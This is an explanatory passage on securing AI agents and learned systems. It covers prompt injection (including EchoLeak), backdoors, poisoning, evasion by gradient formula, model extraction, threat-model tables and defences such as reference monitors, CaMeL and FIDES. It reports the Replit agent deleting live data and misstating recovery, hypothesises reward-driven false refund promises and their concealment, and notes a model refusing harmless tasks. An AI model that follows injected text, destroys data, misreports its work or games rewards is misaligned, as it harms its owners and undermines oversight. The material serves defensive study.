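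Ordinary security methods suit this problem well because loading or running a model always takes much the same few operations. A list of 27 entries was enough to describe the permitted actions across three widely used machine-learning frameworks. No one could write a comparable list of acceptable replies for the email agent.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Official records group EchoLeak with older security flaws in which systems treat data as instructions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of flaws, lists it as command injection. The entry at GCVE, another vulnerability database, was updated in February 2026 to place it in the broader class of injection flaws. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, warned against this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, arguing that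 it leads engineers to expect a cure that may not exist.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever a customer typed. Someone who types a fragment of SQL in place of a name can change what the query does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program gives the database a query with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately as the placeholder's value, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command.

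This premise is sound. David C puts the peak of SQL injection around 2010 and describes it as rare on websites today, after a decade of compromises and data leaks. Still, a parameterised query only prevents data from being treated as an instruction. If a customer enters someone else's account number and the website doesn't check whether the customer is allowed to see that account, the query will return its data.

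The next premise is that a language model has no equivalent of the gap. David C writes that there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers mark off the parts of a model's input, but the markers are also part of the input, and their effect depends on training.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give this premise a mathematical form. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given word starts with the same numbers whether it comes from the company or from a stranger. Suppose an observer sees one such list inside the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate anyone can achieve is

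P = ½ (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of list. It is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.9, the best possible observer is still wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that chooses the model's tool calls and refusals. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence inside that calculation can guarantee that those choices stay the same when an attacker rewords or re-encodes a text without changing its meaning.

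The theorem supports David C's premise, within limits. It assumes that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the deeper layers, where the model has combined each word with its context, but training might make that overlap very small. The property it covers also differs somewhat from resistance to injection, since a model that obeyed every stranger, however the stranger phrased the request, would satisfy it. The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a real model will fail.

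### Training a model to rank its instructions

One objection is that developers can train in the separation that the architecture lacks. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the system message at the top, then the developer, the user and finally the output of tools, which would include a stranger's email. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down the ranks. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the instructions at rank i allow, then

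Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If the company has told the email agent never to reveal supplier contracts, no permitted response can satisfy a stranger's demand for them, so the agent should ignore it. If the company never mentioned contracts, the demand doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the rule for ranking instructions, read literally, allows it and doesn't make up for the missing policy.

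Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, against another model that kept revising its attacks according to what worked. A short program graded every answer. When people then attacked the trained model and adapted as they went, it followed the higher-ranking instruction in 88.2 per cent of responses, up from 63.8 per cent before the training. The trained model also got the top score on a fixed OpenAI test of prompt injection against agents, so a model can get a top score on a fixed test and still fail regularly against people who adapt.

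The training removed about two-thirds of the failures, and larger models may do better. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 11.8 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.882¹⁰). *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) adds that attackers can search automatically for inputs that break any separation that holds only with some probability. Training therefore reduces the risk, as David C accepts, but does not provide a guarantee like the database's.

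### The confused deputy

David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from a story Hardy told in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a computer-sharing company. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the bills.

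The compiler acted as a deputy for both the company and the user, but couldn't indicate whose authority it was using for each file. Its code was correct when written and became unsafe only when someone gave it the extra permission. Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write statistics with its own token and debugging output with one from the user. A user without a token for the billing file couldn't make the compiler write debugging output there.

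The confused deputy explains prompt injection but not behavioural failure in general. EchoLeak fits the description well, and Ravia makes a similar comparison, to an unprivileged program that gets a privileged one to fetch things for it. The Replit deletion doesn't fit, because no outsider was using the agent's authority.

David C draws too sharp a contrast in saying that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in 2016 that capabilities cannot prevent every confused deputy attack, even in a very simple programming language. Capabilities work when the attacker has to name the target explicitly, but they can fail when the attacker only influences the deputy's choice among its own tokens, for instance by supplying a number that the deputy uses to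 pick a file. The email agent is always in this position, since a stranger's words influence which document it opens with its own account.

Rajani and colleagues show that tracking where each value came from can close the gap in ordinary programs. In a language model, nearly every word of the output may depend on every word of the input, so if any of the input came from a stranger, a cautious tracker would have to mark the whole reply as the stranger's. David C endorses a rule with much the same effect, under which a model processing a party's text has only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then open only what the stranger was allowed to see.

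This rule is one of several designs that enforce the separation outside the model. These designs support the stronger objection to David C's pessimism. Pant and colleagues exempt them from their theorem, including those in which a separate program approves or blocks each tool call. If that program reliably blocks the release of contracts to strangers, it removes that risk, even though the model is as easy to confuse as before. David C recommends such safeguards, so the objection mostly narrows the conclusion. The model may always be open to confusion, but a company can rule out specific harms if it can state them as rules and accept the loss of some useful actions.

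Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave some attacks possible. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the details of a tool call even when the agent follows no outside instructions. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills receives a forged invoice with a fraudster's account number. The agent copies the number into the payment, as its owner told it to. The invoice contains no instruction for a filter to catch, so the company has to check the number against its own records, as it would if a clerk were making the payment.

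## Threat models for learned systems

A threat model states who may act against a system, what they want, what they know and what they can access. For the Apache server, it might include anyone on the internet who wants to take the site offline, can read the program's public source code and can open a connection. The double free is a serious problem under that threat model, but much less serious on a server that only a few trusted employees can reach.

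A claim that a system is safe holds only for the attackers in its threat model. If testers only send an email agent hostile messages from outside the company, their results don't show that the agent is safe from a former employee who kept a copy of the model.

A learned system has more points of attack than a web server. Attackers may be able to influence its training data, parameters or everyday inputs, depending on when in its life cycle they gain access.

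### Attacks at each stage

An attacker's first opportunity comes while the developer is collecting data. Anyone who can add or change training examples can try poisoning, which means corrupting them so that the model learns something false. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, tested this on a pedestrian detector, a vision model that a driverless car could use to locate people. Labels in the training images mark the centre of each pedestrian. With a set probability, the attack moved a label to something else, such as a tree or a streetlight, so that the detector would learn to see people where there were none. They report that poisoning 5 to 10 per cent of the data can significantly degrade the detector. In a variant called clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the example but leaves its label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack.

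During training, an employee or contractor with access to the training program can change the labels, the code or the parameters directly. This access is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A pedestrian detector with a backdoor might miss only people carrying a yellow umbrella, so it would probably pass a test on ordinary street scenes. If several organisations train a model together by exchanging parameter updates, a dishonest participant may also learn something about the others' data from the updates.

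Many companies download a trained model instead of training their own. To reach them, an attacker only has to publish an appealing model or replace a popular one. Ordinary security methods can catch hostile code in a model file, but a backdoor lies in the parameters of a file that may otherwise be clean. Zhang and colleagues warn that the pedestrian detector could inherit a backdoor from the image and text models it is built on, which come from outside suppliers.

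At deployment, the company connects the model to accounts, documents and tools. Anyone who can edit those documents can influence the model without changing its parameters, for example by hiding a prompt injection in a price list. A thief who breaks into the server can copy the parameters.

Once the system is in use, an attacker may need only the ability to send it inputs. The stranger who writes to the email agent has this access, which is enough for both prompt injection and evasion. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it. For example, adding text to malware caused Cylance's antivirus to misjudge it.

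Attackers who know the parameters can calculate the best alteration. Training uses the derivative of the error with respect to each weight to make the error smaller. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues used, takes the derivative with respect to each number in the input and makes the error larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The attack moves every number in the input up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Suppose a simple image filter computes a score by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values, which lie between 0 and 1, by a weight and adding up the results. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.03, the attack can shift the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3, although a person might not notice the change in the picture.

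In a white-box attack, the attacker can see inside the model, whereas in a black-box attack they see only its answers. A black-box attacker can still train a substitute model on similar data, calculate a change to an input that fools the substitute, and try it on the real target.

An attacker can also use a model's answers to copy it. If the simple spam filter reports its score, the attacker can send a message in which only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, and read that feature's weight from the score. After sending one message for each feature, the attacker has a complete copy. Copying a network with many layers takes far more queries and usually produces only an approximate copy, so limiting the number of queries each user can make helps.

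Some attackers try to learn about the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data, which could reveal that someone was a patient at the clinic that supplied the records. Language models may also repeat passages of their training text.

### The NIST, MITRE and OWASP catalogues

Three organisations maintain catalogues of these attacks. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is the best for exact definitions. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It separates predictive AI, such as the pedestrian detector, from generative AI, such as the email agent's model. Each attack has a number, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. These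 numbers are useful when a customer and a supplier have to agree on exactly what a test covered. The taxonomy is less helpful for deciding which attacks to worry about, and its section on the security of agents is less than a page long.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on learned systems that runs from the attacker's first preparations to the final damage. It has 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points, such as reconnaissance or getting stolen data out, and lists techniques for achieving them. Fourteen of the tactics correspond to ones in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer networks. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack tailored to it. Attacks on learned systems therefore still involve mostly familiar steps, and a security team can fit ATLAS into its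 existing procedures.

ATLAS is most useful for investigating incidents and planning exercises. MITRE (2026) mapped the behaviour of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to the catalogue and looked for chokepoints, techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking one may stop several attacks at once. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has drafted scripts that imitate prompt injection against a company chatbot, so that defenders can practise.

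The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes ranked lists of ten risks, which help developers decide what to fix first. Its 2026 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third (OWASP, 2026). Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this list treats the model as a component of an application, and that a separate list covers models that act. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates most of the agent risks with an incident, including EchoLeak for hijacked goals and the Replit deletion for "rogue agents". A general ranking may not suit a particular company, however. For example, if a company's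 agent never reads outside material, prompt injection through strangers' emails should not be its first concern.

OWASP's lists also give the most coverage to harm that occurs without an attacker. Misinformation, seventh on the language-model list, can result from a prompt that is merely ambiguous, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. ATLAS covers only adversaries, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an attack.

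### STRIDE and the pedestrian detector

Many security teams already use an older method called STRIDE. An analyst draws a diagram of a system's parts and the data moving between them, then considers six types of threat to each:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission.
- Repudiation is denying an action when no reliable record of it exists.
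- Information disclosure is revealing data to people who should not have it.
- Denial of service is making a system unavailable.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining permissions that one should not have.

Zhang and colleagues applied STRIDE to their pedestrian detector. They divided the system into 16 parts, such as the source of the images, the training process and the stored data, and rated how likely each of STRIDE's six types of threat was for each part. Six of the 96 ratings are high, and five of those concern the incoming images.

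The method identified many threats. It classed poisoned images and backdoored models as spoofing or tampering by an outside source, theft of the model as information disclosure, and flooding the system until no images get through as denial of service. A security analyst could find the denial-of-service threat with no knowledge of machine learning, but Zhang and colleagues included a data scientist in the analysis to find the others. The checklist helps people organise what they already know about attacks.

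Evasion does not fit neatly under either spoofing or tampering. Suppose a pedestrian wears a jacket whose pattern makes the detector overlook people. The camera is genuine and nobody has changed the image file. The choice of category matters because the usual defences against spoofing and tampering are to authenticate the source and sign the data, and this image would pass both checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore added training on altered images and a filter for unusual inputs. Their ratings show the same poor fit. They describe the deployed detector as being at high risk from evasion, but rate it low for spoofing and medium for tampering, and record the danger against the source of the images.

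STRIDE also has no category for harm without an attacker. The detector learned from 2,975 images of streets in German cities. It might overlook more people in places where they dress differently, even if every part works and nobody interferes. Zhang and colleagues handle such shifts outside the matrix, by monitoring the detector in use. They also list ISO/PAS 21448, an existing car-safety standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation.

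### The email agent's threat model

A threat model for the email agent also has to cover harm that no attacker causes, so the first column of this table lists sources of influence, not just attackers.

| Source of influence | Aim | Path | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger who writes to the mailbox | Obtain a supplier's contract | Instructions in an email, which the model follows using the agent's account | The reply contains the contract terms |
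| A vandal | Run up the company's costs | Messages that set off long searches and calculations | A large bill and slow answers for customers |
| A dishonest employee | Get a friend a lower price | Text planted in a document that the agent consults | Customers receive wrong prices until someone finds the text |
| A competitor posing as a customer | Learn the discount rules | Many ordinary questions whose answers the competitor compares | The competitor can undercut the company's offers |
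| Someone who tampered with the model before the company obtained it | Gain a hidden way in | A backdoor triggered by a chosen phrase | The agent passes its tests but discloses documents to anyone who uses the phrase |
| A thief with an administrator's password | Read the contracts | The document store, without using the model | The contracts leak and the agent's logs show nothing |
| No attacker | None | Customers write in a language that was rare in training, or the owner tells the agent to be "as helpful as possible" about prices | The agent misreads orders or quotes a confidential memo |
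| The model itself | Whatever its training has made it tend towards, such as closing enquiries quickly | Permissions that the agent already holds | The agent promises a refund that nobody has approved |

The thief's row could appear unchanged in an infrastructure threat model. The vandal's row describes a form of denial of service, but a single short message may now trigger a large amount of computation. The employee's planted text does more lasting damage than a stranger's email because, as Invicti notes, an injection in stored material can affect every later interaction in which the system reads it.

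The table also helps the company decide which remedies to consider. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of an email summariser. It only needs to read messages, so its owner can remove its ability to send them, and an injected instruction to forward the mailbox will fail. The customer agent has to send replies, so its owner has to look instead at which documents it can open and who can receive them.

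For the row with no attacker, the company has to ask how its customers' messages might change and which of its own instructions could be read in two ways. The number of failures depends on how many messages arrive rather than on an attacker's skill. If one ordinary message in a thousand leads to a bad reply, an agent that answers a thousand messages a day will send about one bad reply daily.

The last row has no close counterpart for a web server, because a server's code and inputs determine everything it does. The nearest comparison is an untrustworthy employee. The model has access to everything in its context and everything the agent's account can reach, but nobody can state its aim with confidence. The row applies whether or not the model has intentions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as an example of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which goes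 further than the evidence, because the agent's false statement that the data was unrecoverable may have been an ordinary error. Either way, no attacker was involved, so the threat model needs to include such cases.

### Research attackers and real ones

A threat model can also include attackers who are rare in practice. Much research on evasion assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and looks for the smallest alteration that works. Apruzzese and colleagues object to this in their paper *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, where the gradient is the set of derivatives in the evasion formula. A criminal who wants to get malware past a filter doesn't care whether the alteration is small and will use the easiest trick that works. The Cylance bypass, for example, took little effort to use once someone had worked it out.

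ATLAS offers one way to check which attacks have been used outside research. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a maturity label for the evidence that attackers use a technique. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, while "demonstrated" and "realized" indicate stronger evidence. In the 2026 data, the general technique of acquiring public AI artifacts is labeled realized, acquiring datasets in particular is labeled demonstrated, and searching journals and conference papers for information about a target's AI is labeled only feasible. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues only modestly, because attackers who read papers leave few traces.

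OWASP's incident data is more direct evidence. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. Ranked by these counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of OWASP's top ten. It stayed first because practitioners voted it first, and their vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": teams defend against prompt injection so heavily that few successful attacks reach a public database.

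That explanation is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried. Comparing organisations with strong and weak defences would help distinguish the two explanations, because the weakly defended ones should suffer many more injections if OWASP is right. The databases can also include flaws like EchoLeak, which no criminal is known to have used, and they miss attacks that companies don't notice or don't disclose.

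Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It still reached only seventh place because the vote made up 75% of the score and the incident record 25%. The gap suggests that security specialists may pay too much attention to clever attackers and too little to systems that make errors without being attacked.

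Researchers still have good reasons to study unusually strong attackers. When anyone can download a model, its defences need to work against someone who knows every parameter. The skill of attacking models may also become less rare as AI spreads it, as has happened with the skill of finding software flaws. Incident records are therefore more useful for deciding what a company should fix this year than for predicting how long a defence will last.

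### The security mindset and AI alignment

The table's last row leads to a dispute about how developers should train models. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Some researchers think alignment needs the security mindset, the habit of searching for every way a system could fail because someone will eventually find one.

In *Security Mindset*, a security professional writing as elspood argues that a system will have any failure mode its designers did not plan against. Elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, used to ask software teams to write at least three "abuser stories" for every new feature, each describing a way to misuse it. If the feature lets an email agent send replies, one story might describe a customer who asks the agent to put a promise in writing.

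Another lesson is that blocking known attacks does not fix the underlying flaw. Every year, elspood reported the same flaw to one client, whose website let an attacker insert a script into its pages. The client kept writing more elaborate filters for the latest attack and never fixed the way the site produced its pages. Retraining the email agent on last month's malicious emails could easily repeat this mistake. elspood still recommends keeping lists of known attacks, because the software industry had to see many examples before it understood the proper fix. With very capable AI, elspood fears that the first real example could be fatal.

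Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejected the comparison between AI alignment and computer security in a 2023 reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. In security, a defence that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Pope argued that training has no such opponent. If a training method produces a well-behaved model 99 per cent of the time, the mathematics of training won't change to defeat it. He also thinks good values don't require resistance to every possible input. Torture could make almost anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that everyone has bad values.

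Pope accepts that users attack finished models and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. Defenders of the security mindset build on the second point. Training searches for parameters that score well, and it can exploit a gap in the scoring even when no adversary is involved. Suppose the company rewards its email agent for closing enquiries. A model that falsely promises refunds will close them faster than one that investigates. An abuser story written before training might have exposed this gap. If hiding the false promises also raises the score, training may produce a model that works against its owner.

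Pope answers that models trained on vast amounts of human writing have learned what people usually mean by their instructions, so they exploit such gaps less than earlier systems did. We need experiments, rather than the analogy with security, to find out how far this is true. Pope's argument is strongest when applied to choosing a training method, where a small failure rate stays small.

A low error rate gives much weaker assurance once an email agent is in use. If 1 per cent of ordinary emails lead to a bad reply, an agent that answers a thousand emails a day sends about ten bad replies. An attacker who works out what those emails have in common can raise the error rate well above 1 per cent by sending only emails of that kind.

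## Treating the model as an untrusted component

A company may never be able to stop its email agent's model from sometimes following a stranger's instructions, but it can limit what the stranger gains. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, by Mihai Christodorescu and colleagues, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the security policy outside it. The researchers later condensed this work into a position paper, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

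Operating systems already treat programs as untrusted. People run web browsers without first proving them flawless, because the operating system checks each request the browser makes for a file or a connection. An agent's tool calls can go through the same kind of check. Christodorescu and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, along with most tools and everything the tools return. The trusted computing base consists of the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor that applies it.

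The aim is to prevent forbidden actions whatever their cause. In the Replit case, a rule against deleting live data would have prevented the deletion. A forbidden request that the monitor blocks doesn't count as a security failure.

### A monitor that is right 99 per cent of the time

Using a model as the monitor makes it part of the trusted computing base, whether the agent's own model is told to follow the policy or a second model approves each tool call. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* compares this with a processor's no-execute setting, which stops the processor from running data as code. That setting would offer little protection if the processor sometimes failed to enforce it.

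A model that refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time grants it the other 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. The same is true of models trained to rank their instructions. No one can prove that the model will always apply the policy, because no exact specification describes what it will do.

This argument is strongest where attempts take little effort and the attacker can learn from them. A check that catches 99 per cent of accidental mistakes prevents most of the harm from accidents, so a model can still be useful as an extra check, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard that keeps a stranger from accessing the contracts.

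### Least privilege and GitLab issue 745

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. The developer of a phone app can list those permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, whereas an agent's purpose changes with every request.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a browser to work on GitLab, a website where software teams track numbered issues. The user types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". The agent needs permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. It should have no access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session.

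Then the user adds, "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent now has to read the whole issue but has no reason to write anything. Keeping the old permission would be risky, since other people wrote the issue and may have planted instructions in it. The system could clear the agent's memory and work out new permissions from the new request alone. That is secure, but the agent loses what it learned during the first task. If the system keeps the memory, it has to choose the new permissions while text from outsiders is already in the model's context.

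Even the right permissions for summarizing issue 745 are debatable. If that issue depends on another, a helpful agent would read the other one too, although only the text of the page suggested it. This ability to pick up new instructions while working also makes prompt injection possible.

Companies can apply a less exact form of least privilege without predicting each task. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports advice from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Their rule is that "the model is never the control", and they recommend limiting each search to records the user can already open and filtering the results before they reach the model.

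They also warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The company's email agent has all three. Its job requires the last two, so the company can restrict only its access to sensitive data, for example by limiting searches to the sender's own orders.

### Complete mediation of tool calls

Complete mediation is the reference monitor's rule that every action must pass through the check. In an agent, the obvious place for the check is the program that carries out tool calls, which can compare each request with the policy before acting on it. A rule on the email tool isn't enough if the agent can also send data from a command line.

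Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, built a prototype that treats a payment agent as untrusted. The agent proposes a payment, and a separate program checks details such as the amount, the recipient and the required approvals. If the payment passes, the program issues a signed token that is valid once, for that exact payment. The payment system verifies the token before moving money, so nobody can get approval for one recipient and then substitute another.

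Gong and colleagues ran 36 simulated attacks against three versions of the system. An agent with direct access to payments accepted all 36. A version with ordinary checks in the software that ran the agent, but no token tying the approval to the payment, accepted 20. The separate control program accepted none, and all three versions accepted the eight legitimate payments. The tests didn't use a live language model, and the researchers expected a mandatory check to accept none of the attacks it was designed to stop. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as specified, but it doesn't show how many frauds it would prevent at a bank.

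### Following information through the agent

Two actions can each be acceptable alone but harmful together. The email agent may need to open a contract and to write to a customer, but it shouldn't put the contract's contents in the message. Information flow control addresses this by labeling data and keeping the labels attached as the data moves.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for confidentiality and another for integrity. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two items x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

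readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ana and Ben can read the contract, and Ana, Ben and the customer can read the price list. Only Ana and Ben can then read a message that draws on both. The monitor allows an email only if every recipient is on the message's list of permitted readers, so it blocks this message if it is addressed to the customer.

The integrity label records whether the data is trusted. Anything that depends on untrusted data also becomes untrusted. A policy can require that only trusted data influences the decision to take a consequential action, such as making a payment.

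These rules are easy to apply in ordinary programs but awkward with a language model, because a cautious tracker has to give each output the labels of everything in the context. After reading a few documents, the agent may be unable to send anything to anyone, a problem called label explosion. Owners can authorise exceptions that release a secret or treat a piece of outside data as trusted, but deciding safely when to do so is a long-standing problem in security.

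### Eleven attacks on real products

Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven published attacks on agents and other AI products and judged which security principles each violated. Their table also covers tamper resistance (protecting the trusted computing base from alteration) and the "human weak link" (designing for people's mistakes).

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
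| Information flow control | 11 | A planted instruction led the coding agent Devin to send secrets to an attacker |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Claude Code could run some commands without approval, whether or not the task needed them |
| Complete mediation | 3 | Microsoft 365 Copilot searched for private data without a check that the user had authorised each step |
| Tamper resistance | 2 | The coding agent Amp could change its own security settings |
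| Human weak link | 2 | A web page tricked an agent into running a harmful command, much as fraudsters trick people |

The counts are approximate. The case descriptions mention three violations that the table omits, including a least-privilege violation in an attack on ChatGPT's memory feature. The sample is also narrow, since Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the analysis, published ten of the eleven attacks.

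All eleven attacks are marked for information flow. This is to be expected, because a prompt injection uses untrusted text to influence an action, so almost any successful one will break a rule about information flow. The more useful finding is that five of the attacks are not marked for least privilege, which suggests that tighter permissions alone would not have been enough. Engineers also need a practical way to control what untrusted text can influence.

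### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Suppose a company uses it to answer customers' questions about deliveries:

1. A planning model reads the company's instructions and the descriptions of the tools, but not the customer's email. It writes a short program that will open the email, extract the order number, look up the delivery date and reply to the sender.
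2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out these steps. It opens the email and stores the text where the planning model can't see it.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number. It has no access to tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks the values against any security policy that the company has set.
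5. The interpreter looks up the date and sends the reply.

If the email also asks for a supplier's contract, the request has no effect because no step in the program opens contracts. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that outside text can affect which planned branch the program takes but can't add a new action. The customer could still give someone else's order number, so the company also needs a policy requiring that the order belong to the sender.

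Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how well the protection works and how much it hinders ordinary work. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with prompt injections planted in the data, so that a coordinating agent divides the work among several specialised agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration, and also measured how many of 97 harmless tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

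Across five models, attackers achieved their aim in an average of 12.9 per cent of attacked tasks without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on every agent. The remaining successes all occurred when one agent included outside text in its instructions to another. An extended version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL on each agent | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Completed with CaMeL on each agent | Completed with multi-CaMeL |
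| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |

Even with zero successes in 949 attacked tasks, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4 per cent, and that bound applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. The reduction in task completion is much clearer, with GPT-4.1 completing fewer than a third as many tasks with multi-CaMeL as without it. The strongest models did better. Fable 5 refused 52 of the harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, but on the other 45 its completion rate fell only from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent.

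Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can take an extra step, whereas a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. The program also sometimes continued when it should have stopped. On a second benchmark, which covered industrial maintenance tasks, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the program used it without detecting the substitution.

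Other measurements of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of unprotected agents. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results in which CaMeL with OpenAI's o4-mini-high completed between 62.5 and 81.4 per cent of tasks in each part of AgentDojo. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it completed only 1.4 per cent of the travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The reduction depends on the planning model and the set-up, so a company would have to measure it on its own work.

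Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures cover only the protection that comes from fixing the plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. After each tool call, it compares the result's label with the label of the planning model's context. If the result is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

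Some tasks require the planner to have some information about the hidden data. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can use a quarantined model to check for such a request and restrict its output to yes or no. The planner receives only that answer, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading the contents.

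The hiding alone did not stop every attack. On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. Adding the checks to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but made the agent much less useful.

Those tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the completion rates are dated. An unprotected agent completed 75 per cent of the office tasks. With policy checks it completed 37 per cent, while FIDES with the same checks completed 59 per cent. In banking, the figures were 98.8, 37.5 and 52.5 per cent, in the same order. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A system that refuses to follow instructions in untrusted documents has to refuse that request, even when the file is a genuine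 bill.

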